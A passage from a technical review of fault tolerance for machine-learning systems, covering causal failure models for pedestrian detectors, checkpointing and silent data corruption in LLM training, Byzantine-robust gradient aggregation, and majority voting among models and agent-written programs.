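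Classical methods for analysing the consequences of a failure do carry over to learned models, which saves a lot of work. If a car's detector reports an empty road while somebody is crossing, the car doesn't brake, and the severity depends on its speed, whether the detector is a neural network or handwritten code. Many test methods also carry over because they treat the component as a closed box. Engineers can also use fault injection on a neural network by cutting connections or changing weights at random.

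The argument is weaker for designing protection. "An incorrect output for some input" covers both a detector that misses a person in one frame out of thirty and one that misses the same person in all thirty, but simple filtering over time corrects only the first. A list of consequences also doesn't help anyone trace a wrong output to its cause. Salay and colleagues report that training data violate the standard's assumption of a complete specification, and they advise against learning the entire path from camera to steering wheel in one model. Their claim is best read as a narrow one about the effects of failure, and most of the obstacles remain.

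### Burton's causal model

Burton keeps the chain of fault, error and failure from Avizienis and colleagues, but replaces the fault with an insufficiency, which is a weakness in what the model has learned. A model can have an insufficiency even if its code has no mistakes and its hardware works perfectly.

The chain starts with a cause, such as too few training images of people wearing reflective strips. The cause leaves the model with an insufficiency, here an inability to recognise such people. The insufficiency remains dormant until a triggering condition uncovers it, such as a road worker stepping into the headlights. The detector then makes an error by returning no detection. The error leads to a failure only if the processing after the model doesn't compensate for it and the car takes an unsafe action.

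So the clothing is a trigger and need not be called a fault. A bad training set causes the fault. The model also separates errors from failures, unlike a simple count of wrong outputs. Burton requires a pedestrian detector to correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of *N* images. A miss in a single image can be a harmless error, but misses throughout the sequence are a failure.

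Engineers can then use a familiar technique, failure modes and effects analysis, in which they go through the possible failures of a component one by one and look for causes and remedies. Part of Burton's analysis for the detector looks like this in simplified form:

| Error | Insufficiency | Remedy during design | Remedy during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Small changes in the input alter the output | Training on deliberately altered images | Proof that changes up to a certain size have no effect |
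| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation to new cases | Balanced training set | Comparison with data from another sensor |
| False alarm | Poor generalisation after distribution shift | None listed | Detection of inputs unlike the training data |
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation to new cases | Balanced training set | None listed |

The road worker example belongs in the second row. A radar could reveal the miss by detecting an object where the camera detects none, unless the strips also cause the radar to miss the worker. The last row has no remedy during operation, so it can only be addressed in the design.

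Burton also gives the requirement a mathematical form. For an input *i*, let *A*(*i*) mean that the assumptions about the surroundings hold, and *G*(*i*) that the system's output meets its guarantee. Ideally, *G* would hold for every input that satisfies *A*. Nobody can prove that for a realistic system, so Burton asks for a sufficiently high probability instead:

*P*(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system meets its guarantee.

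Calculating the left side requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs, and nobody knows this for a road. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people in ordinary clothes and 80% of people in reflective strips. If one person in 10,000 wears strips, it misses about 0.11% of all pedestrians. Near a construction site, where one in 20 wears them, the same detector misses about 4.1%. Burton therefore proposes using the share of failures among the inputs measured instead, which treats all inputs as equally likely. He concedes that every such measurement can only approximate the failure rate in operation.

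Each remedy during operation must also reach a required detection coverage for its class of errors. This coverage corresponds to the diagnostic share in the IEC table and would give a learned model its missing entry there. But Burton leaves the designer to supply figures for the coverage, the critical range and *N*. He also does not address how to show that the assumptions in *A* continue to hold on the road. A designer could satisfy the inequality by assuming that people wear ordinary clothes, without making the road worker any safer.

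Even with all these numbers, an engineer has to infer the system's real performance from separate measurements. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants to make it as small as possible. Engineers can use his model to identify which quantities to look for, but obtaining them is another problem, in part because statistical testing has limits.

### Inputs as faults

Most earlier research on the fault tolerance of neural networks dealt with internal damage such as dead neurons. Galloway and colleagues study adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a model go wrong. They propose treating these inputs as external faults and asking, as engineers do about other faults, whether performance falls gradually or collapses as the fault gets worse.

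They measured performance by how much a prediction *T* reveals about the correct label *Y*:

*I*(*T*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *T*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the prediction, and *H*(*Y* | *T*) is the uncertainty left afterwards, both in bits. For the paper's house-number images, perfect predictions would make the difference 3.2 bits. The paper plots this difference against the strength of the disturbance for a small network trained with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small.

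The version without the penalty classified 94% of clean images correctly, compared with 90% for the version with it. But when an attack pushed each digit towards one particular wrong digit, the version without the penalty lost more information, about 0.75 bits at the lowest point compared with about 0.50, and lost it more abruptly. A team that looked only at accuracy on clean images would have picked the less tolerant network. Random noise did the least harm to both, so a test with random noise alone would have overstated their tolerance. The evidence comes from one small architecture and 1,000 images, but the method would work for other models.

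A tolerance curve would be harder to apply to clothing, because it needs a scale from mild to severe and the IIHS results don't follow any obvious one. When the dummy wore white, the Honda did better under 10 lux of street lighting than under the recommended 20, and the Mazda slowed less as the light improved. It also seems odd to call a safety vest a fault when the braking system exists to protect the person wearing it. The term "fault" fits an attacker's manipulated image much better.

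### Resilience as an open challenge

Delseny and colleagues name resilience, which they use as a synonym for fault tolerance, as one of seven main challenges for certifying systems with learned components. They distinguish it from robustness, the model's ability to cope with inputs somewhat outside its normal range. Resilience matters once the model has failed and the rest of the system has to prevent an overall failure.

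They consider two kinds of fault during operation, adversarial inputs and conditions that don't match those in training. In their view, most classical techniques still apply in principle, but their requirements are difficult to meet with learned models. A monitor could check a calculation by working back from the output to the input, but the label "pedestrian" isn't enough to recover the original image. It could also check properties that must always hold, but these are difficult to state for images. Redundant models help only if they don't fail together, and their independence is difficult to demonstrate.

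The white paper leaves the main steps of fault tolerance as open questions: how to detect inputs that are wrong or outside the model's domain, which architectures to rely on, how to build a trustworthy indicator of whether the model is working properly, and how to recover from an abnormal state. Recovery is perhaps the least familiar of these problems. The tank controller can return to a state saved before the bit flip and work correctly again. But reloading the car's detector from a saved copy restores the same weights, so it still misses the road worker.

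## How are hardware faults and faulty participants tolerated?

When a computer crashes in the middle of training, the standard remedy is to reload a saved copy of the model. Designers can list, count and assign a rate to crashes, wrong arithmetic and misbehaving participants. Classical fault tolerance works best on these faults because it starts from assumptions about which faults can occur, how many and how often.

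### Crashes and the checkpoint interval

A large language model trains for weeks on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). In most set-ups, every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next, so one crash stops the whole job. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's 2024 figures for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters. Training ran on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, and hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. *FailBench* reports more than 400 interruptions in total.

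To recover from crashes, a training job saves checkpoints at regular intervals, each containing the model's parameters and the running averages that the training procedure needs. After a crash, the job reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps it had completed since then. Saving more often takes more time but leaves fewer steps to repeat.

The best interval follows from a short calculation. Let *C* be the time one checkpoint takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A crash falls on average halfway between two checkpoints and costs *T*/2 of repeated work, so repetition takes up a share *T*/(2*M*):

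lost share = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

−*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so *T* = √(2*CM*)

This is the Young–Daly formula, long familiar in scientific computing. At the best interval, the two overheads are equal and add up to √(2*C*/*M*).

Suppose saving a checkpoint pauses training for 60 seconds and the job crashes every 3 hours on average, close to the Llama 3 rate. The best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes, and the job loses about 10.5% of its time. The exact interval matters little, since doubling it to 38 minutes would raise the loss only to about 13%. Faster checkpoints help much more. If each one paused training for only 5 seconds, the best interval would be five and a half minutes and the loss 3%.

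The formula assumes that crashes arrive at random at a constant rate and that *T* is much shorter than *M*. The second assumption may not hold in very large clusters. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of more than 3,000 interruptions a week for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A single job using the whole cluster would crash about every 3.4 minutes, and if it needed a minute to save, it would make little progress.

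### What a crash costs in practice

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to notice a crash and restart. In tests on eight GPUs, *FailBench* killed one worker in each of eight set-ups, which covered seven training architectures, one of them in two versions. Six set-ups halted, and their surviving workers took about 600 seconds to register the failure because that is the default time limit in the training software. Shortening the limit to 30 seconds in one set-up cut detection to 30 seconds. With a crash every 3 hours, a 600-second wait takes up 5.6% of the time, more than half as much as the total loss from well-spaced checkpoints.

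Two set-ups kept training after a worker crashed. In one, a central server combines the workers' results without waiting for all of them. This set-up detected the crash after about 5 seconds and lost 14% of its throughput, roughly one worker's share out of seven. In the other, called gossip training, each worker exchanges parameters only with its neighbours. Its throughput rose by 18% because the crashed worker's neighbours had fewer partners to wait for, but the model learned no faster.

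The researchers then compared ways of preserving the training state. In the architecture below, workers pass gradients (the computed corrections to the parameters) around a ring, and each worker has about 205 megabytes of state to save:

| Mechanism | Slowdown without crashes | Time to restore the state | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint on disk every 100 steps | 0.48% | about 155 ms | about 50 |
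| Copy in another worker's memory every 100 steps | 3.78% | about 17 ms | about 50 |
| Copy in another worker's memory at every step | 372% | about 17 ms | at most 1 |
| Emergency save after a warning | none by design | about 900 ms, including the save | almost none |

Restoring from the copy in memory is nine times faster than restoring from disk, but this saves only 138 milliseconds per crash. That is worth the extra slowdown only if a crash occurs at least once every 4.2 seconds. An emergency save adds no slowdown until a crash is imminent, but it requires almost a second of warning and doesn't protect against unpredicted crashes.

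The ranking changes with the size of the state. When each worker held about 2.6 gigabytes of state, copying it to memory every 100 steps slowed training by 14% to 176%, depending on the architecture, because one copy could take longer than the 100 steps. An emergency save took about 10 seconds.

Several crashes at once were harder to tolerate. One mechanism kept two spare copies of the state for this purpose, but the job blocked before it could use the second. Only gossip training reliably continued after two simultaneous crashes or three in quick succession. Recovery therefore requires both a safe copy of the state and a way for the surviving workers to re-form the network that connects them.

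For 123 of the 133 workable combinations, the recovery time is only an estimated lower bound, because when a set-up halted, the time limit killed the program before it could record a recovery. In separate tests, restoring took 20% to 120% longer than such estimates. Results from eight GPUs are also weak evidence of the absolute overhead on 10,000, though overhead probably depends on architecture and state size in the same way.

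### Restarting only the part that failed

Restarting everything is especially wasteful in reinforcement learning, which many developers use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning. Inference machines generate attempts at a task, called rollouts. A scoring procedure rates the rollouts, and training machines use the scores to update the model. One round can last minutes or hours, and a full restart discards all unfinished rollouts.

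Chen and colleagues built RobustRL, which restarts only the group of machines with the fault. It detects faults differently on training and inference machines, because an idle GPU suggests a fault on a training machine, but an inference machine may just be waiting for a search engine to reply. RobustRL declares a training machine faulty after five minutes without the relevant GPU activity. If an inference machine produces nothing for 60 seconds, RobustRL contacts it and declares it faulty only if it doesn't respond. An inference machine can replace a failed training machine, so no spare has to be kept idle.

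RobustRL also saves a checkpoint after every round. This would take too much time in ordinary training, where a step takes seconds, but here saving blocks training for less than 5 seconds per round. On 256 GPUs, with faults injected into the training machines in 10% of the steps, RobustRL spent over 80% of its time on useful training, compared with 60% for ByteRobust, which restarts the whole job. The complete training run was 8.4% to 17.4% faster. A crash in one of RobustRL's managing programs still restarts everything.

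Crashes cause another difficulty when a model is learning to act as a software agent. The model edits files and installs programs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and after a crash the files may no longer match what it has read. In an example from *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an infrastructure fault produced an out-of-memory message. The model mistook the message for part of its programming task and changed its next action, so it did not expose the real bug. Training on that attempt would teach the model from behaviour that the fault had altered.

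The chance of encountering such a fault grows with the length of the task. When the researchers injected faults with a probability of 0.5%, about 9% of attempts encountered one, as expected from 19 independent chances per attempt. Their system, Belayer, saves the model's text, the files and the running programs together between actions. It tries to do this while the model is composing its next response, when the environment would be idle anyway.

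Belayer also keeps a prepared standby for each inference worker. A full copy of the model would use too much GPU memory, so the standby reuses the failed worker's stored weights and rebuilds the rest. The researchers examined 58 reports of failures in inference software and found no sign in 48 that the fault involved the weights or the reserved working memory. Workers recovered up to 42 times faster than with a cold start, and environments recovered 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than the baseline. But reusing the weights is only safe if they are intact, and Belayer does not cover faults that silently change them.

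### Wrong values without a crash

In silent data corruption, hardware computes a wrong value without reporting a fault. Restarting from a checkpoint doesn't help if nobody notices the error, and the checkpoint may already contain corrupted values.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. Only three caused a visible training failure. At the rate of all 18 incidents, a job the size of Llama 3's would have one about every five days. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites one disruption every one to two weeks for Google's Gemini models and six in 54 days for Meta. The three companies used different hardware and detection methods, so the figures agree only in order of magnitude.

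Faulty GPUs are hard to find because most of their results are correct. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. When the researchers replayed the calculations that had triggered an alarm, some GPUs erred every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices.

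Testing GPUs before use is not enough. Only a quarter of the incidents in the study appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. The vendor attributes the late incidents to electrical stress that gradually changes the circuits' resistance.

When corruption does cause a crash, the error message may point to the wrong place. In one incident, a GPU miscounted some data and the program stopped several operations later with an error about mismatched sizes, although the code at that point was correct. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

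The two ByteDance studies differ on whether memory is a source of faults. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because error-correcting codes protect it, but Lei and colleagues found one GPU whose memory flipped a bit without triggering that protection.

### How a wrong value spreads

The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. Training often uses a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 flips, the value changes by less than 1%. If the highest exponent bit flips, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect.

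The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. In the forward pass of a training step, the model computes its predictions and the loss, which measures how wrong they are. In the backward pass, it computes the gradients used to update the parameters. The researchers corrupted matrix multiplications on one GPU while it trained small language models. Faults in the forward pass usually caused at most a brief disturbance. Faults in the backward pass directly affected the parameters, and some raised the overall size of the gradient from about 2 to as much as 10<sup>19</sup>.

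Training software normally shrinks a gradient whose size exceeds a set limit, which contained the worst effects of faults. But if the size is infinite, the software multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by infinity, which is zero, so the whole step is lost. In a large job that sums the gradients of all GPUs, one faulty GPU could wipe out a step's work on thousands of others.

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined which forward-pass errors have lasting effects. A language model uses intermediate values called queries and keys to determine how much each word influences the processing of the others. Errors in these values barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors in most other places caused a large spike that faded, so an engineer who watches only for spikes would miss the more persistent damage.

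The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Xia and colleagues measured lasting deviations against the differences between fault-free runs, which were less than 0.001. In their tests, the backward pass also appeared to be the bigger problem. With ten corrupted values per fault, protecting only the queries and keys reduced one model's final deviation from 0.0172 to 0.0169, while protecting only the backward pass reduced it to 0.0003.

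That protection needs no extra hardware and doesn't require faults to be detected. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 makes the number larger. For example, a gradient of 2<sup>−20</sup> has its exponent stored as 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the software first multiplies all gradients by 2<sup>15</sup>, the stored exponent becomes 01111010, and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536. A corrupted gradient then tends to become negligible rather than dominate the update. The software undoes the scaling before it updates the parameters.

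Both studies injected artificial faults into small models, at far higher rates than occur in real hardware. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* studied real defective hardware and found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

### Checksums, limits and repetition

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time in a language model, and it has a cheap check. Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices:

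*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *AB* = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. We can get the same sums without the product by adding up the rows of *B*, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by these two numbers. This gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU had computed 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product would add up to 97 instead of 93, revealing an error in that row. A similar check on the columns would give 76 instead of 72 for the second column. Together, the checks locate the wrong entry and show that it is 4 too large. For large matrices, they take far less computation than a second multiplication.

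Rounding makes this harder in practice, because 16-bit numbers are so coarse that the two sums differ even on healthy hardware, which can hide a real error. Lei and colleagues avoided this by summing the results inside the chip, where they still have 32-bit precision. Their check then caught nearly all injected errors as large as the typical 32-bit rounding difference. When the check used 16-bit results, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected at a comparable rate.

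Checksums also rely on a mathematical relationship that many operations lack. Altenbernd and colleagues consider checksums difficult or impossible to define for non-linear steps, so using them alone leaves part of the model unprotected.

Range limits are simpler and also work during inference. Engineers record the normal range of a model's internal values, and the software replaces any value outside it with the nearest limit. If the values in a layer normally never exceed 6, a faulty value of 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> would be reduced to 6, which is still wrong but much less harmful. Errors within the normal range go undetected. Limits are harder to set during training because gradients can become extreme even without a fault.

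The most general method is to compute something twice and compare the results. Many training jobs already discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later, so Lei and colleagues compare compact fingerprints of the original and recomputed results. This caught 12 of their 18 incidents. The complete system, which also uses checksums on a sample of operations, slowed training by only 0.86%. It caught all eight machines in a group with a history of corruption, while the vendor's tests caught two. No single method in the system caught all eight. The comparison understates how well the vendor's tests work, because all eight machines had passed such tests before they went into service. The researchers know of one faulty GPU that the system missed.

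Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a training step only when the size of the parameter updates jumps suddenly. Checking for these jumps slows training by about 1%. In a model with 350 million parameters, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.25 to 3.37, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.25. However, the researchers switched the faults off during the repeated steps.

Xia and colleagues made the same simplification, assuming that faults are transient, but all the incidents Lei and colleagues detected came from permanent defects. Most such defects cause errors only intermittently, so repeating a computation on the same GPU will usually give a different result. But if a GPU always makes the same error, comparing the two results won't reveal it. This is a common-mode failure, because both computations depend on the same defective part. Zheng and colleagues avoid it by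 giving two groups of machines the same data and comparing their results.

That comparison requires healthy machines to produce bit-for-bit identical results, which training software does not normally guarantee. So Zheng and colleagues had to fix the random numbers and the order in which machines add up their results. They measured no noticeable slowdown, and their system has dealt with 40 incidents.

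### Participants that send anything

In a Byzantine fault, a participant in a distributed system behaves arbitrarily, whether through malfunction or malice. One example is a GPU that sends corrupted gradients. Another is a computer controlled by an attacker in federated learning, where hospitals or phones train a shared model without revealing their data.

Training systems usually combine gradients by averaging them, which lets one participant distort the result. Suppose five participants send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The average is 20.8, although the four honest participants sent values near 1. An attacker who knows the other values can produce any average. Sending −9 instead of 100 makes the average −1, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0 if the attacker sends 100 or any other high number.

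A trimmed mean lies between the two methods. The server sorts the values, removes the *b* largest and the *b* smallest, and averages the rest. With *b* = 1, it removes 0.9 and 100 and gets (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 ≈ 1.03. The server repeats this for each of the millions or billions of components in a real gradient. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed this method and the median in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018).

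Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), treats each gradient as a whole. It looks for the gradient with the closest neighbours. With *n* participants, of which at most *f* are faulty, the server

1. computes the squared distance between every pair of gradients;
2. adds up, for each gradient, the distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours;
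3. uses the gradient with the lowest sum and ignores the others.

In the example, *n* = 5 and *f* = 1, so each gradient gets a score from its two nearest neighbours. Each 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. The values 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each, and 100 scores about 19,582. Krum picks 1.0. It discards all the other participants' gradients, so the result is noisier than an average when everyone is honest.

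The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The number of faulty participants must stay below a known limit. Krum requires *n* > 2*f* + 2, so five participants can tolerate one fault and seven can tolerate two. A trimmed mean must remove at least as many values at each end as there are faulty participants. The server must be trustworthy. The honest gradients must be independent, noisy estimates of the same true gradient, and for Krum the noise must be small relative to that gradient. The true gradient shrinks towards the end of training, so this last condition eventually fails. The noise also lets an attacker go undetected by sending 0.9 at every step, a value that an honest participant might have sent.

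These methods are difficult to apply inside a large computing cluster because the GPUs typically add up gradients as they pass them along, so no machine sees all the individual values needed to compute a median. Xia and colleagues use the same idea on a smaller scale by comparing a summary number from each worker with the median of the others, for selected layers. At the chosen alarm threshold, this caught between 15% and 85% of injected faults, depending on the model and the number of corrupted values.

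### When honest participants disagree

When all participants draw on the same kind of data, having more of it makes a faulty gradient easier to recognise, because each honest gradient is less noisy and the honest gradients are therefore closer together. This does not work when participants have different kinds of data.

Suppose five hospitals send 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, and at most one of them is faulty. If the fifth hospital is faulty, the correct average of the honest values is 1. If the fifth is honest but treats unusual patients, and one of the hospitals that sent 1 is faulty, the correct average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 5)/4 = 2. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases. If it answers 1.5, it is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other answer is further off in one of the two cases. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller error, however much data each hospital collects.

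Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a general version in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). If a fraction *δ* of the participants may be faulty and the mean squared distance of the honest gradients from their average is *ζ*², then on some problems no algorithm can reduce the squared gradient error below the order of *δζ*². A designer can lower this limit by admitting fewer untrustworthy participants or by making the honest participants' data more alike, but neither is always possible.

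The median in this example is 1, which ignores the fifth hospital. If that hospital is honest, the rule makes the model worse for its patients without preventing any attack.

### What theory guarantees about faults inside a model

A similar calculation applies when neurons, the computing units of a network, fail and output zero. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of neurons whose values lie between 0 and 1. Losing one neuron changes the output by at most its weight. If the network is accurate to within 0.05, the application tolerates an error of 0.10, and no weight exceeds 0.01, the network can lose any five neurons and stay within the tolerated error.

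El Mhamdi and Guerraoui extended this kind of bound to networks with many layers in *When Neurons Fail* (2017). Each later layer can amplify an error, so the number of lost neurons a network is guaranteed to tolerate can fall quickly with depth. The bound covers the worst case, and a real network may survive many more losses. For the guarantee to hold, the network must be more accurate than the application requires and spread its work over many neurons with small weights.

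*A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (Wu, Wang and Grama, 2024) analyzes how much data a learner needs to find the most fault-tolerant model in a given class. If faults strike at random, the problem is equivalent to ordinary learning. If an adversary chooses the fault, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of ways faults can alter a model, even for a very simple class of models. The learner needs substantially fewer examples when the only faults are deleted neurons. The theory therefore depends on a list of possible faults, as classical fault tolerance does.

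Such a list can include flipped bits, crashed machines and dead neurons, but tolerating all of these faults does not fix the pedestrian detector that misses people wearing reflective strips. The detector can fail this way even if every GPU computed its gradients correctly, every participant was honest and all the checksums match.

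## Does voting among several models mask errors?

Three copies of the detector that misses the road worker would all miss him, so their vote would also report an empty road. Voting can help if the other models detect what one misses. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority output.

In machine learning, engineers replace the teams' programs with separately trained models. The voter counts the outputs if they are labels and can take the median if they are numbers. Voting is more complicated for pedestrian detectors because the voter must first match the boxes from different models that show the same person, usually by how much they overlap. It also needs a rule for how many detectors must agree before it accepts a detection.

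### What independence would give

Suppose each of three versions fails on a share *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent. The vote fails if exactly two versions fail, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three do, which has probability *p*³. The sum is

failure rate of the vote = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 1%, this is about 0.03%, or one thirty-fourth of a single version's failure rate. The formula shows that voting helps only when *p* is below one half. If each version fails on 60% of inputs, the vote fails on about 65%.

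Separate teams do not guarantee independent failures, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 50 is hard, each version has a 50% chance of failing on it, and no version ever fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of all inputs, as before. But the vote also fails on half of the hard inputs, or 1% of all inputs, so voting gains nothing even though no team copied from another.

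### Shared failures set the limit

A simple way to include dependence is to assume that a fraction *β* of each version's failures has a common cause that affects all versions at once, and that the rest are independent. The vote can't mask the shared failures, so

failure rate of the vote ≈ *βp* + 3*q*² − 2*q*³, where *q* = (1 − *β*)*p*

If *p* is 1% and a tenth of the failures are shared, the shared part contributes 0.1% and the independent part 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate under full independence, and four fifths of it comes from the common cause. Extra versions barely reduce it:

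| Shared fraction of failures | Vote of three versions | Vote of five versions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.030% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.039% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 0.124% | 0.101% |
| 30% | 0.315% | 0.300% |

Going from three versions to five cuts the vote's failures by a factor of 30 if the versions fail independently, but by less than 5% if 30% of each version's failures are common to all of them.

### From 27 programmers to 48 generated programs

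In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program uses radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and produces 241 output bits. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before the main test of a million cases, where a single wrong bit counted as a failure. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

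Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with language-model systems that write, run and correct programs by themselves. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and gave each one attempt. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong answers in the 200 acceptance cases. The remaining 48 went on to the million test cases.

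Given each program's failure rate, two or more should fail on the same case 115 times if failures are independent, with a standard deviation of about 11. This happened 429 times, which is 29 standard deviations higher.

Ron and colleagues attribute the joint failures to a few recurring bugs. Their totals are consistent with 18 programs sharing one bug that affects 419 cases and two others sharing a different bug that affects 10, which adds up to exactly 429. The same assumption reproduces the results of their voting experiment, described below.

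The larger group probably comes from calculating the wrong circle. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much bigger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If the permitted radius is 6, such a program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

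Another group of errors arose because the specification was unclear about which of two angles to compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison function allows a small tolerance, so the two angles give different answers very close to the limit.

### What the votes gained

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members of a group failed on the same case. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases and a group of three on 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

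Voting reduced failures, but by far less than it would have if failures were independent. With an individual failure rate of 387 in a million, the formula predicts about 0.45 failures per million for a group of three, and the observed rate was almost 300 times that. Under the common-cause formula, about a third of the failures behaved as if they were shared.

A single bad program also accounts for much of the gain from voting. It failed on 10,469 cases, which contributed 218 to the average of 387 failures per program. The other 47 programs averaged 173, so finding and discarding the bad one would have achieved most of the same improvement.

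The researchers also report that 11,844 groups never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed either, and any group with two of them is certain to win every vote:

| Programs in the group that never fail | Number of groups | Groups that never fail |
|---|---|---|
| three | 2,925 | 2,925 |
| two | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| one or none | 7,000 | 1,548 |

Of the 11,844 groups with no failures after voting, 10,296 (87%) had none because at least two of their programs were flawless. In 2,925 of those, all three programs were flawless, so there were no errors to mask. Among groups with two or three faulty programs, voting removed all failures in only 22%.

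However, nobody could have known in advance which programs were flawless, because all 48 had passed the same acceptance test. A program picked at random had a 44% chance of failing at least once in the million cases, compared with 32% for a random group of three. Voting was most useful for protecting against a very bad program, since the worst group failed on 419 cases, compared with 10,469 for the worst program.

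### How often models make the same mistake

The replication tested programs written by models. The same question arises when models give the answers directly. If two of three models give the same wrong answer, they outvote the correct one. If their wrong answers differ, no answer has a majority, so the voter can at least detect a problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

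Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared a mistake. The measure doesn't include how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it can't give a vote's failure rate by itself. But it does show that designers of a voting system can't assume that models will choose different wrong answers.

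Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model judges another's answers. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

Forecasting errors have a size and a direction, which allows a different test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

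That conclusion goes too far, because part of the correlation is built into the measure. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and pick random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolve to "yes". Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those studies defined errors in the same way.

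The figure is more informative about the value of averaging. If three forecasters have errors of equal size with a pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2*r*)/3 of the error variance. With *r* = 0.77, this is 85%, compared with 33% for independent errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and no average of the three can remove that shared bias.

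### Redundancy effectiveness

A vote among good models can have a low failure rate even if voting contributed nothing. To separate the two effects, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

redundancy effectiveness = (*R*<sub>vote</sub> − *R*<sub>single</sub>) / (*R*<sub>indep</sub> − *R*<sub>single</sub>)

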